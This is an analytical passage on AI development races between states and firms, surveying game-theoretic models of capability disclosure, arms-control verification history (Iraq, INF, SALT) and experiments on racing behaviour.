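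Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end of a race. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and the United States then spent heavily and gave less attention to safety. But it had also entered the war by then, which could explain the haste equally well.

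They also cite Sputnik as a close race that publicity made worse, and the missile gap as a race in which secrecy led the United States to believe it was far behind. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race, while countries that openly trail the nuclear powers have mostly not tried to catch up. These examples illustrate the argument but do not test it, because there is only one for each combination of gap size and available information. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

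Both models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues then consider the case where the loser's carelessness can cause one too, because both sides run dangerous tests during the race. Risk goes up in all three information cases, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer.

### What changes when safeguards are visible

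These results concern capability disclosure. In both models, each state chooses its safety level without seeing the other's, so neither can become more careful because its rival has. The models therefore can't represent a race to the top, which is defined by that response. Their results are a good reason to be cautious about publishing test scores near the end of a close race, but they don't justify hiding safety procedures.

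With the same payoffs, a visible safeguard could make the race safer. In the race without luck, with an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.09, the leader could irrevocably commit to full safety and let the laggard see this before the laggard chooses. The laggard could then win with a safety level just under 0.91, so the chance of disaster would drop from 90 per cent to about 9 per cent. The leader would lose the race, but its expected payoff would fall only from 0.1 to 0.091. If the gap were below about 0.083, the leader would do better by making the commitment.

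With a gap of 0.45, the same commitment lowers the chance of disaster only from 50 to 45 per cent, and the leader's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.055, so a leader that far ahead would refuse. Openness about safeguards is therefore most attractive in the close races where openness about capabilities does most harm. The commitment has to be irrevocable. Otherwise, once the laggard had chosen, the leader could win by dropping a tiny part of its precautions, and a laggard that foresaw this would not relax.

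In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good. He is more worried about sharing source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities, which could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that caused a delay or limited performance. He favours partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

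Publishing code can help a rival catch up, as well as revealing how far behind it is. In the race without luck, a publication that shrank a known gap from 0.45 to 0.09 would raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 per cent. A government could avoid this by announcing a test result without publishing the method, although the rival would still learn that the result is achievable. Bostrom still expects openness about code and science to bring mostly benefits in the short term, since more people could use the technology at little cost.

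Sharing safety techniques can also make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models states that decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. They can also deploy a weaker version that they understand well. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard always deploys its most powerful version if the chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent it can hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. A safety technique that cut the risk from 18 to 16 per cent would make each deployment safer but the whole race more dangerous, because the laggard would no longer hold back.

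Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a partial safety advance until they can reduce the risk substantially. Between bitter enemies, however, even a modest improvement is worth sharing, because those states may already be deploying their most dangerous systems. Researchers therefore need to know, before sharing, whether anyone is currently holding back because the technology is dangerous.

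### When a laggard is more dangerous than an equal

Stafford and colleagues also challenge the idea that close races are the most dangerous. In their analogy, runners who are level near the finish have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is slightly behind may be able to win only by taking a shortcut. In their model, a laggard with high enmity and a fairly effective weapon will deploy it before it is safe, and the leader may take more risks in response. If the laggard draws level, the danger falls because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

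The two accounts differ because their models give states different choices. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a state decides on safety once, and being level with its rivals makes it desperate, whereas in Stafford's model it can wait and learn, which gives level rivals a reason to be patient. Stafford and colleagues also find that a tie is more dangerous than a gap if enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with. In the 2026 race experiment mentioned earlier, players who lagged took more risks, which fits the account of a frustrated laggard better than the account of desperate level rivals.

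Disclosure also works differently in this model. Both states always know where they stand, so disclosure matters only if it helps the laggard advance. Openness would make the race safer if it turned a capable, hostile laggard into an equal, but could make it much more dangerous if it turned a hopeless laggard into a capable one. Stafford and colleagues add that a state likely to lose its lead would have a reason to use it quickly. They are reluctant to recommend that third countries deliberately widen or narrow the gap between rivals, and think that reducing enmity may do more good. Enmity is the only factor in their model that never makes a race safer when it increases.

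### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can also share technology as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, describes a leader and a laggard racing towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would shift the balance between them. Research sometimes yields useful knowledge and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both. In the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

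If the leader shares its technology in exchange for the laggard not racing, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has tested. Money would not work as well. The laggard could take a single large payment and race anyway. Regular payments would stop once the leader was so far ahead that the laggard no longer posed a threat, and a laggard that foresaw this would never agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

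Whether both sides accept a bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. When the near-term benefits of research are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race with or without a bargain. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their example, both sides accept at a gap of two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader would rather race because it is likely to win.

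Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. Being able to cheat a little might even help by making the deal attractive enough for the laggard to join. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that the leader could probably see. The terms are still hard on the laggard, which gives up its chance at the breakthrough and suffers the consequences of losing once the leader achieves it. A government that expected the leader to dominate it afterward would sign only if it thought it would lose anyway.

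Stafford and Trager offer the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some of the others relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and that critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology.

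A leader may also refuse to share. In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study countries that divide their resources between consumer goods and arms. Better technology helps a laggard produce both. If conflict is possible, each side responds to a transfer by arming more. The laggard still gains overall, but the leader can lose, especially if the initial gap is wide and conflict is likely. The leader will block the transfer if it would lose.

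Data on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018 fit this account. Using sanctions as a sign of conflict, Camacho and colleagues find that when there is conflict and a large technological distance, technology flows less often from leaders to laggards than between other pairs of countries. Patents are only a rough measure of shared knowledge, and the transfers in this study were not made in exchange for a promise of restraint. But the finding suggests that governments are least willing to share technology with the rivals they most need to restrain.

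### Restraint without a bargain

States might also hold back out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from losing control, C, is measured on the same scale. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing control can be much worse than losing the race.

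The formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states that care only about winning. In a race with decisiveness m = 10, each state races whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, they are in an assurance game. If luck matters twice as much (m = 5), the assurance game runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. A believable disclosure of one state's plans can decide the outcome only in this middle range.

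The middle band disappears when one state has a lead. If that lead is 0.2 and m is again 10, the leader pauses and the laggard races for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. Proving to the laggard that the leader has paused would not help, because the laggard prefers to race whether or not the leader pauses. Evidence that the technology is more dangerous than the laggard believed might help, because it would raise the laggard's estimate of C, and both states pause when C is above about 3.6.

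Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are already rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern grew in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show that any government would give up a decisive advantage because of it. Under their "pause", two states still compete, but they take every precaution, and one eventually wins safely. The result supports an agreement to build superintelligence carefully more directly than an agreement not to build it. Roussel and colleagues also conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain, as Armstrong's results suggest.

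*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model that suggests the opposite. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety research advances at half their top speed. Pacing would then lower that growth by 5 percentage points, so both firms would be better off pacing if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year.

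Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing can both be stable. In their model, pacing is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its internal progress for a fixed time, until it deploys what it has built, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The firms in the model care about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

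Secrecy about capabilities can be safer in Armstrong's model because each side makes a single choice, and knowing the gap only helps it judge how much safety it can maintain and still compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side keeps observing the other and can respond, and the prospect of a response helps restrain both. The same disclosure of a state's progress could therefore provoke a close rival that is already racing but reassure one that has started to hold back. A government that wants to use capability disclosure to slow a race has to establish some expectation of restraint first, then keep its progress visible for as long as the restraint is supposed to last.

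## The trade-off between transparency and security

A state that lets a rival see its progress usually reveals other things too. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how well it is defended and what other weapons it has. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this side effect is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their arms.

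The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle settle their disputes on the same terms by bargaining, without first paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they arm instead is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. This does not explain why states refuse monitoring, which can remove that fear.

### The two requirements

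In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may build a new weapon and the other tries to find out whether it is doing so. Without an agreement, the first state arms, and the second either tolerates this or responds with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. Under an agreement, the first state stays unarmed and gets a better settlement of the dispute in return. It loses that reward if the other state catches it cheating.

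Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects a secret programme in a given round. The programme costs k per round and succeeds with probability λ. S is what the two states together would lose if the agreement collapsed, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if its rival caught it, and d is the discount factor. An agreement can deter cheating if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

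The left side is the most a party can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The lowest τ that satisfies the condition, τₘᵢₙ, is the level of transparency the agreement requires. If spies and satellites provide that level on their own, the agreement needs no inspectors.

If they don't, the first state has to open up, but that openness also must not help the monitoring state so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. What the monitoring state could get by exploiting the openness, plus what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, must not exceed the total value of peace to both states. This sets a ceiling, τₘₐₓ, on how much the inspected state can safely show, so an agreement with inspections is possible only if τₘᵢₙ ≤ τₘₐₓ.

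Suppose peace is worth 10 to the two states together. If they fought now, the monitoring state could expect 6 and the other state 2. With the new weapon, the other state could expect 9 from fighting. Let d be 0.9, λ 0.1 and k 0.01. Then S is 2 and G is 7. The monitoring state must therefore have at least a 27 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme in each round. If its own intelligence gives it only a 10 per cent chance, it needs inspectors.

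If every extra 10 percentage points of detection shifts 0.2 of the expected result of a war from the inspected state to the monitoring state, any detection rate from 29 to 76 per cent would support an agreement. If every 10 points shifts 0.6 instead, no agreement is possible, because deterring cheating requires a rate of at least 36 per cent, while the inspected state is safe only up to 32 per cent. The minimum rate needed to deter cheating rises with the size of this shift because the monitoring state wants more in return for not attacking, which leaves less to reward honesty.

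In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors may also learn things that would weaken a state in a fight, so even an unarmed state may refuse to let them in. A government that treats a refusal as proof of arming can therefore be badly wrong.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

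After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not do this alone. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterward, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

But the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown. The CIA put agents into the inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. An inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have shown it how to reach him.

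Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that Iraq obstructed inspectors almost only at palaces and security sites, and that recordings of Saddam's meetings include discussions of the danger to his safety. Both findings are consistent with the theory. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Baliga and Sjöström use a competing account, in which Saddam kept his enemies guessing to deter them, but Koblentz found no evidence that he was trying to deter Iran.

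Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, but their evidence does not fully support this. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had another reason to resist permanent inspections. It is also unclear whether Washington would have left Saddam in power if he had proved he was disarmed.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to spot, but not armies or air forces. Conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch to war quickly, so limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors. The Allies had already shown in Germany that such inspections could work. France insisted on them, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France learned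 of the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

An agreement on armies that included no inspections would have contradicted the theory, as would British cabinet papers showing that Britain opposed inspections for reasons unrelated to secrets. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman also consider whether governments limited warships because they saw them as offensive weapons, which would fit Jervis's argument, but they find little sign of this in the records of the negotiations.

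The superpowers understood the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. In 1951 CIA analysts wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union usually refused inspections, but it accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where it had little to lose, which suggests that it did not object to inspections on principle. American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they considered unsafe for the United States because they were confident that Moscow would refuse. An offer of openness is therefore weak evidence of good intentions if the side making it expects a refusal.

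The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, included inspections. Satellites could not track the missiles reliably because their launchers could move at night. The United States first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American stealth and radar technology. American engineers instead designed a sensor for the gate of a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a permitted one. The sensor measured the second stage of each missile leaving the plant, which distinguished the two types without opening the canister.

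Soviet leaders also decided around this time that inspections were less dangerous than they had thought. In a 1986 debate about conventional forces, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, and the politicians outvoted him. This evidence is weak, because leaders who want an agreement may persuade themselves that inspections are harmless. The sensor is better evidence, since it reduced what inspectors could learn, regardless of what the politicians wanted.

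The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They are therefore important cases, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause that share of the spending.

### What satellites changed

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles and bombers at their existing numbers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either, but thought they could not detect Soviet cheating without inspections. In 1972 the two countries signed the SALT I agreement, which limited missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Egel and Vaynman (2021) explain in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the two countries no longer needed inspectors because they could rely on satellites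 and other "national technical means".

In the model's terms, satellites raised τ without anyone having to enter a military site. American satellites could count missile silos but not the missiles inside them, so SALT I restricted launchers, whereas the failed freeze had focused on missiles.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a different explanation. By 1962, American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme and its missiles, so the two were hard to tell apart. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. A 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the new ease of telling them apart to these differences, and hardly at all to better satellites.

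Both changes probably mattered, since a distinctive silo helps only a rival that can see it. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to refuse in 1964, when a freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. By the 1970s it had caught up.

Detecting a violation did not always stop it or end the agreement. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by developing a radar system at Krasnoyarsk in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and it did not resolve the violation with the United States until 1989. In the model, a state that catches its rival cheating ends the deal, but the ABM Treaty survived, and the two sides negotiated the INF Treaty while the violation was unresolved. Egel and Vaynman conclude that abandoning an agreement is often the wrong response to cheating, because the agreement may still provide information that would otherwise be hard to get.

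### Civilian technology and military secrets

Vaynman and Volpe also explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they consider how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use. This depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between uses. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more intrusive inspections have to be.

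They also consider integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more about other systems that depend on it. Inspectors checking a drone factory for armed drones might also discover weaknesses in other military drones and see commercial designs that a competitor could copy.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. Some changed character over time, giving 29 cases.

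| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreement was possible with close inspections in some cases. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Agreements almost always failed. |

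Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also produce material for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also recognised that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

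Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, American intelligence thought it could easily identify a satellite carrying nuclear weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the American and Soviet armed forces both relied on satellites for many purposes. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times. The Soviet Union asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon.

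These results fit the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and only two cases fall in the most favourable category. The least favourable category has only one successful agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they still count as support for the theory because it had serious verification problems. That is reasonable if the question is whether states can verify an agreement, but less convincing if the question is whether they will sign one.

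Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst category. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and states will use AI in so many ways that showing a rival how one system works could reveal a great deal about others. They think the obstacles to agreements limiting AI are insurmountable, and suggest that states regulate what they do with AI instead of what they possess. But a state may then discover a rival's violation only after it has caused harm.

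### What disclosures about AI prove and give away

The trade-off is more severe for some kinds of information about AI than for others. The table below applies the two requirements to four things a state or company might disclose.

| Disclosure | What it can prove | What it gives away | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing use | Whether a project has enough computing power to train an advanced system | Targets for an attack, and possibly how much capacity the armed forces have | Satellites, chips that report how their owners use them, inspectors |
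| Test results | What a model did under particular conditions | How close the race is, and sometimes knowledge about weapons | Outside testers who repeat the tests |
| Safeguards | Which precautions a developer takes | Weak points, and methods that may also improve performance | Auditors and whistleblowers |
| Incident reports | That a particular failure happened | Flaws that an attacker could exploit | Auditors with access to records, and whistleblowers |

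Computing use is the closest parallel to the missile silos of 1972 because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, watching a large data centre by satellite reveals nothing a rival could not already learn. But satellite images do not show what the computers inside are doing. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that checking would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. Chips that report on their own use could supply some of the missing information, but the owner would have to trust that they reported nothing else.

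A developer can easily publish test results, but they don't prove that it lacks a dangerous capability. A model that fails a test might succeed with better instructions or further training, and a rival cannot be sure that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere. Letting foreign testers examine the model would help, but it could expose secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve information that governments want to keep secret. An equivalent of the INF sensor would reveal only whether the model had passed an agreed test, although both sides would still have to trust the device and confirm that it was examining the right model.

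Safeguards can sometimes be shared with little risk to security. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safeguards cannot always be separated from performance in this way. Bucknall and colleagues cite a common training method in which people rate a model's answers, which can make the model both safer and more capable. Publishing a safeguard is also little evidence that a developer follows it in daily practice, unless auditors or employees can report whether it does.

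A rival can usually believe a state's report of an accident, because a state has little reason to invent one that embarrasses it. But rivals can learn almost nothing from a lack of reports, because a state that hides its accidents looks the same as one that has none. Auditors could compare the reports with internal records, but those records might reveal what the system was doing when it failed.

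Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on verification methods. They compared the risks of cooperating in four areas of AI safety research and found that verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable. They did not compare the benefits and do not claim to have identified the best areas for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent with joint experiments on monitoring nuclear tests, which Egel and Vaynman credit with changing both governments' views of what the instruments could do.

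Joint work carries its own risk, because a partner could hide a backdoor in the equipment. Even the INF sensor raised suspicion of this kind. Americans designed it and had to explain it to their Soviet counterparts, who later alleged that it collected images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

### Whether imperfect checks are enough

Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. They defend only an agreement not to build superintelligence. Building it would require the largest data centres, unlike most civilian AI, and the economy would not depend on a system that did not yet exist. States could also protect their secrets by keeping the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI.

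The first point is the most vulnerable because companies also use very large data centres to train general-purpose systems for ordinary customers. If superintelligence emerged from a series of improvements to commercial models, inspectors would have to decide which improvement went too far, and a state could keep approaching the limit while claiming a civilian purpose.

Katzke and Futerman also defend imperfect checks on the grounds that a state can tolerate some doubt about its rival. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice as long as there is at least an 11 per cent chance that the rival will do the same. Even a poor inspection system could provide that much confidence.

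As in the earlier assurance game, this threshold depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the required probability would rise to 50 per cent. If holding back alone meant a loss of 50 instead of a payoff of 0, it would rise to 86 per cent. The second change seems to follow from Katzke and Futerman's own premises, since a state that held back alone would be at the winner's mercy. They argue that a race would be almost as disastrous, and if mutual racing were also worth −49, the required probability would fall back to 11 per cent. The case for weak checks therefore depends on convincing governments that joining a race is nearly as bad as losing one.

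Fear of a shared loss may also weaken the threat that enforces an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce one. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that would suffer badly in a conflict may let its rival arm instead of fighting. Suppose a war in the example at the start of this discussion would leave the monitoring state with 5 and its rival with 1, instead of 6 and 2. The monitoring state would then rather let its rival arm than fight, so the rival would have less to fear from being caught. Shared fear makes weak checks sufficient only if it also makes each side unwilling to build the weapon.

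### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the United States and China develop advanced AI together. They think disarmament would sacrifice too much, because a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up its benefits for medicine, science and the economy. But a country can share a copy of a model at almost no cost and still use the model itself, so the leading country could remove its own military advantage by sharing its best model.

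The obvious way to cheat would be to build a better model in secret and share an inferior one. To guard against this, Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. It would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, hire the best researchers from both countries and receive both governments' AI investment. As long as it stayed ahead of every other project, neither country would have to worry that the other was hiding something better. Each country would adapt the shared model to its own political values and get about half of the computing power for running it.

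Under this plan, a state needs to verify only that its rival has no secret project better than the joint one, whereas a ban would require it to verify that its rival has no secret project at all. But a state that cheated would start with everything the joint laboratory had learned and would need only a modest improvement to get ahead. The laboratory would also give each country close access to the other's researchers and methods, which is the exposure that makes governments refuse inspections. Goldstein and Salib regard the flow of ideas between the two countries as an advantage, and it would be one if both governments were committed to staying level with each other.

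The plan also assumes that both governments would put their money and computers into the laboratory instead of a secret rival project, but it includes no inspections to confirm this. To check that they had divided their computing power equally, each government would need to know how many chips the other owned, including undeclared ones.

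## Experiments on how people respond to a rival's visible choices

The models discussed so far assume that states respond to information in a particular way. Experiments can test how people actually respond, although the participants are usually students or paid volunteers playing for small sums. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a miniature technology race in which each player could see what the other had just done.

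### A race between online players

Of the 471 people recruited through the website Prolific, 340 finished the experiment. Each player ran a company that competed with another player's. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing what the other was choosing. A Safe move took the company 1 step forward and an Unsafe move took it 1.5 steps. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points.

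An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

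The table below uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to show how many points a player can expect if both players make the same kind of move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the table shows an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. A player does better staying Safe at 60 per cent if the rival is at least 68 per cent likely to stay Safe too, and at 90 per cent if the rival is at least 3 per cent likely to do so. Real players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves within a race. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step,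 and in a nine-round race it carries at most a 10 per cent risk of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected players' willingness to gamble, measured by a choice among six lotteries, to predict how often those players chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, even though always choosing Unsafe was a very poor strategy at the higher risk.

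In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the summary table and the statistical tests support it. The lower risk may not explain the whole difference, because this group played later and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a 60 per cent maximum.

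### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round on. An unplanned search like this is more likely than a test of a single prediction to turn up a fluke.

Players became more likely to choose Unsafe after seeing their rival do so, which was the clearest pattern. The coefficient for this effect was about 0.6 in the fullest version of the statistical model. For a player who had just chosen Safe, an effect of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

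The type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance gives a smaller coefficient, 0.28, which falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). This model allows each pair of players to have its own usual rate of Unsafe moves. Two players who copy each other will drift towards a shared rate, so the model may count some of the copying as part of that rate. The rival's influence is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also warn that each move depends on the whole race up to that point, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a single move.

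The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, the effect of a player's position depended on what both players had just done.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Lagging players were significantly more reckless than leaders only after a round in which both had been Safe. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it stops being significant if the model leaves out what players did in the first round. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates suggest that leaders were more reckless than laggards. The experiment therefore gives only slight support to the idea, from Stafford and colleagues' model, that a frustrated laggard is the main danger.

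### Why visibility can work in both directions

Copying can spread caution as easily as recklessness. If two players always repeat each other's last move, their first moves determine the whole race. Two players who start Safe stay Safe, and two who start Unsafe likewise never change. If one starts Safe and the other Unsafe, they swap moves every round. The players may have identical aims in all three races.

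Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When players strongly favoured strategies that earned more, always playing Unsafe won out at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the winning strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start Safe and then copy. The last result is partly an artefact of the game, in which only winners can suffer a setback. A player who starts Safe and copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so avoids it. In a real AI race, the winner's accident could also harm the loser.

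People in the experiment chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, so they had more Unsafe choices than Safe ones to copy. Players in every group saw their rival's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment does not show whether they would have been safer without this information. Hiding it might have stopped players from copying Unsafe moves, but it would also have stopped them from being reassured by Safe ones.

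The screens also combined a rival's progress, which resembles capability disclosure, with its accumulated risk, which is closer to safeguard disclosure. These two kinds of information can have opposite effects in race models. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that more transparency could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, but their experiment did not test this. They leave it, along with monitoring and commitments, to future experiments.

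### Announcing a concession

When both sides are copying each other's recklessness, one has to make the first careful move. Osgood designed his GRIT strategy for this situation. A state using it announces small concessions and then carries them out. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, tested the strategy on 96 people, half of them women, who each played against a simulated opponent.

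The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the second block of rounds, it kept cooperating half the time with some people. With others it followed GRIT, announcing a conciliatory strategy and carrying it out with some retaliation. In the last block it always cooperated with everyone.

People who faced GRIT cooperated more in the second block. They still cooperated more in the last block, when the opponent no longer retaliated against anyone who exploited it. Because the opponent behaved identically towards everyone in that block, the difference there must have come from what people had seen or heard earlier.

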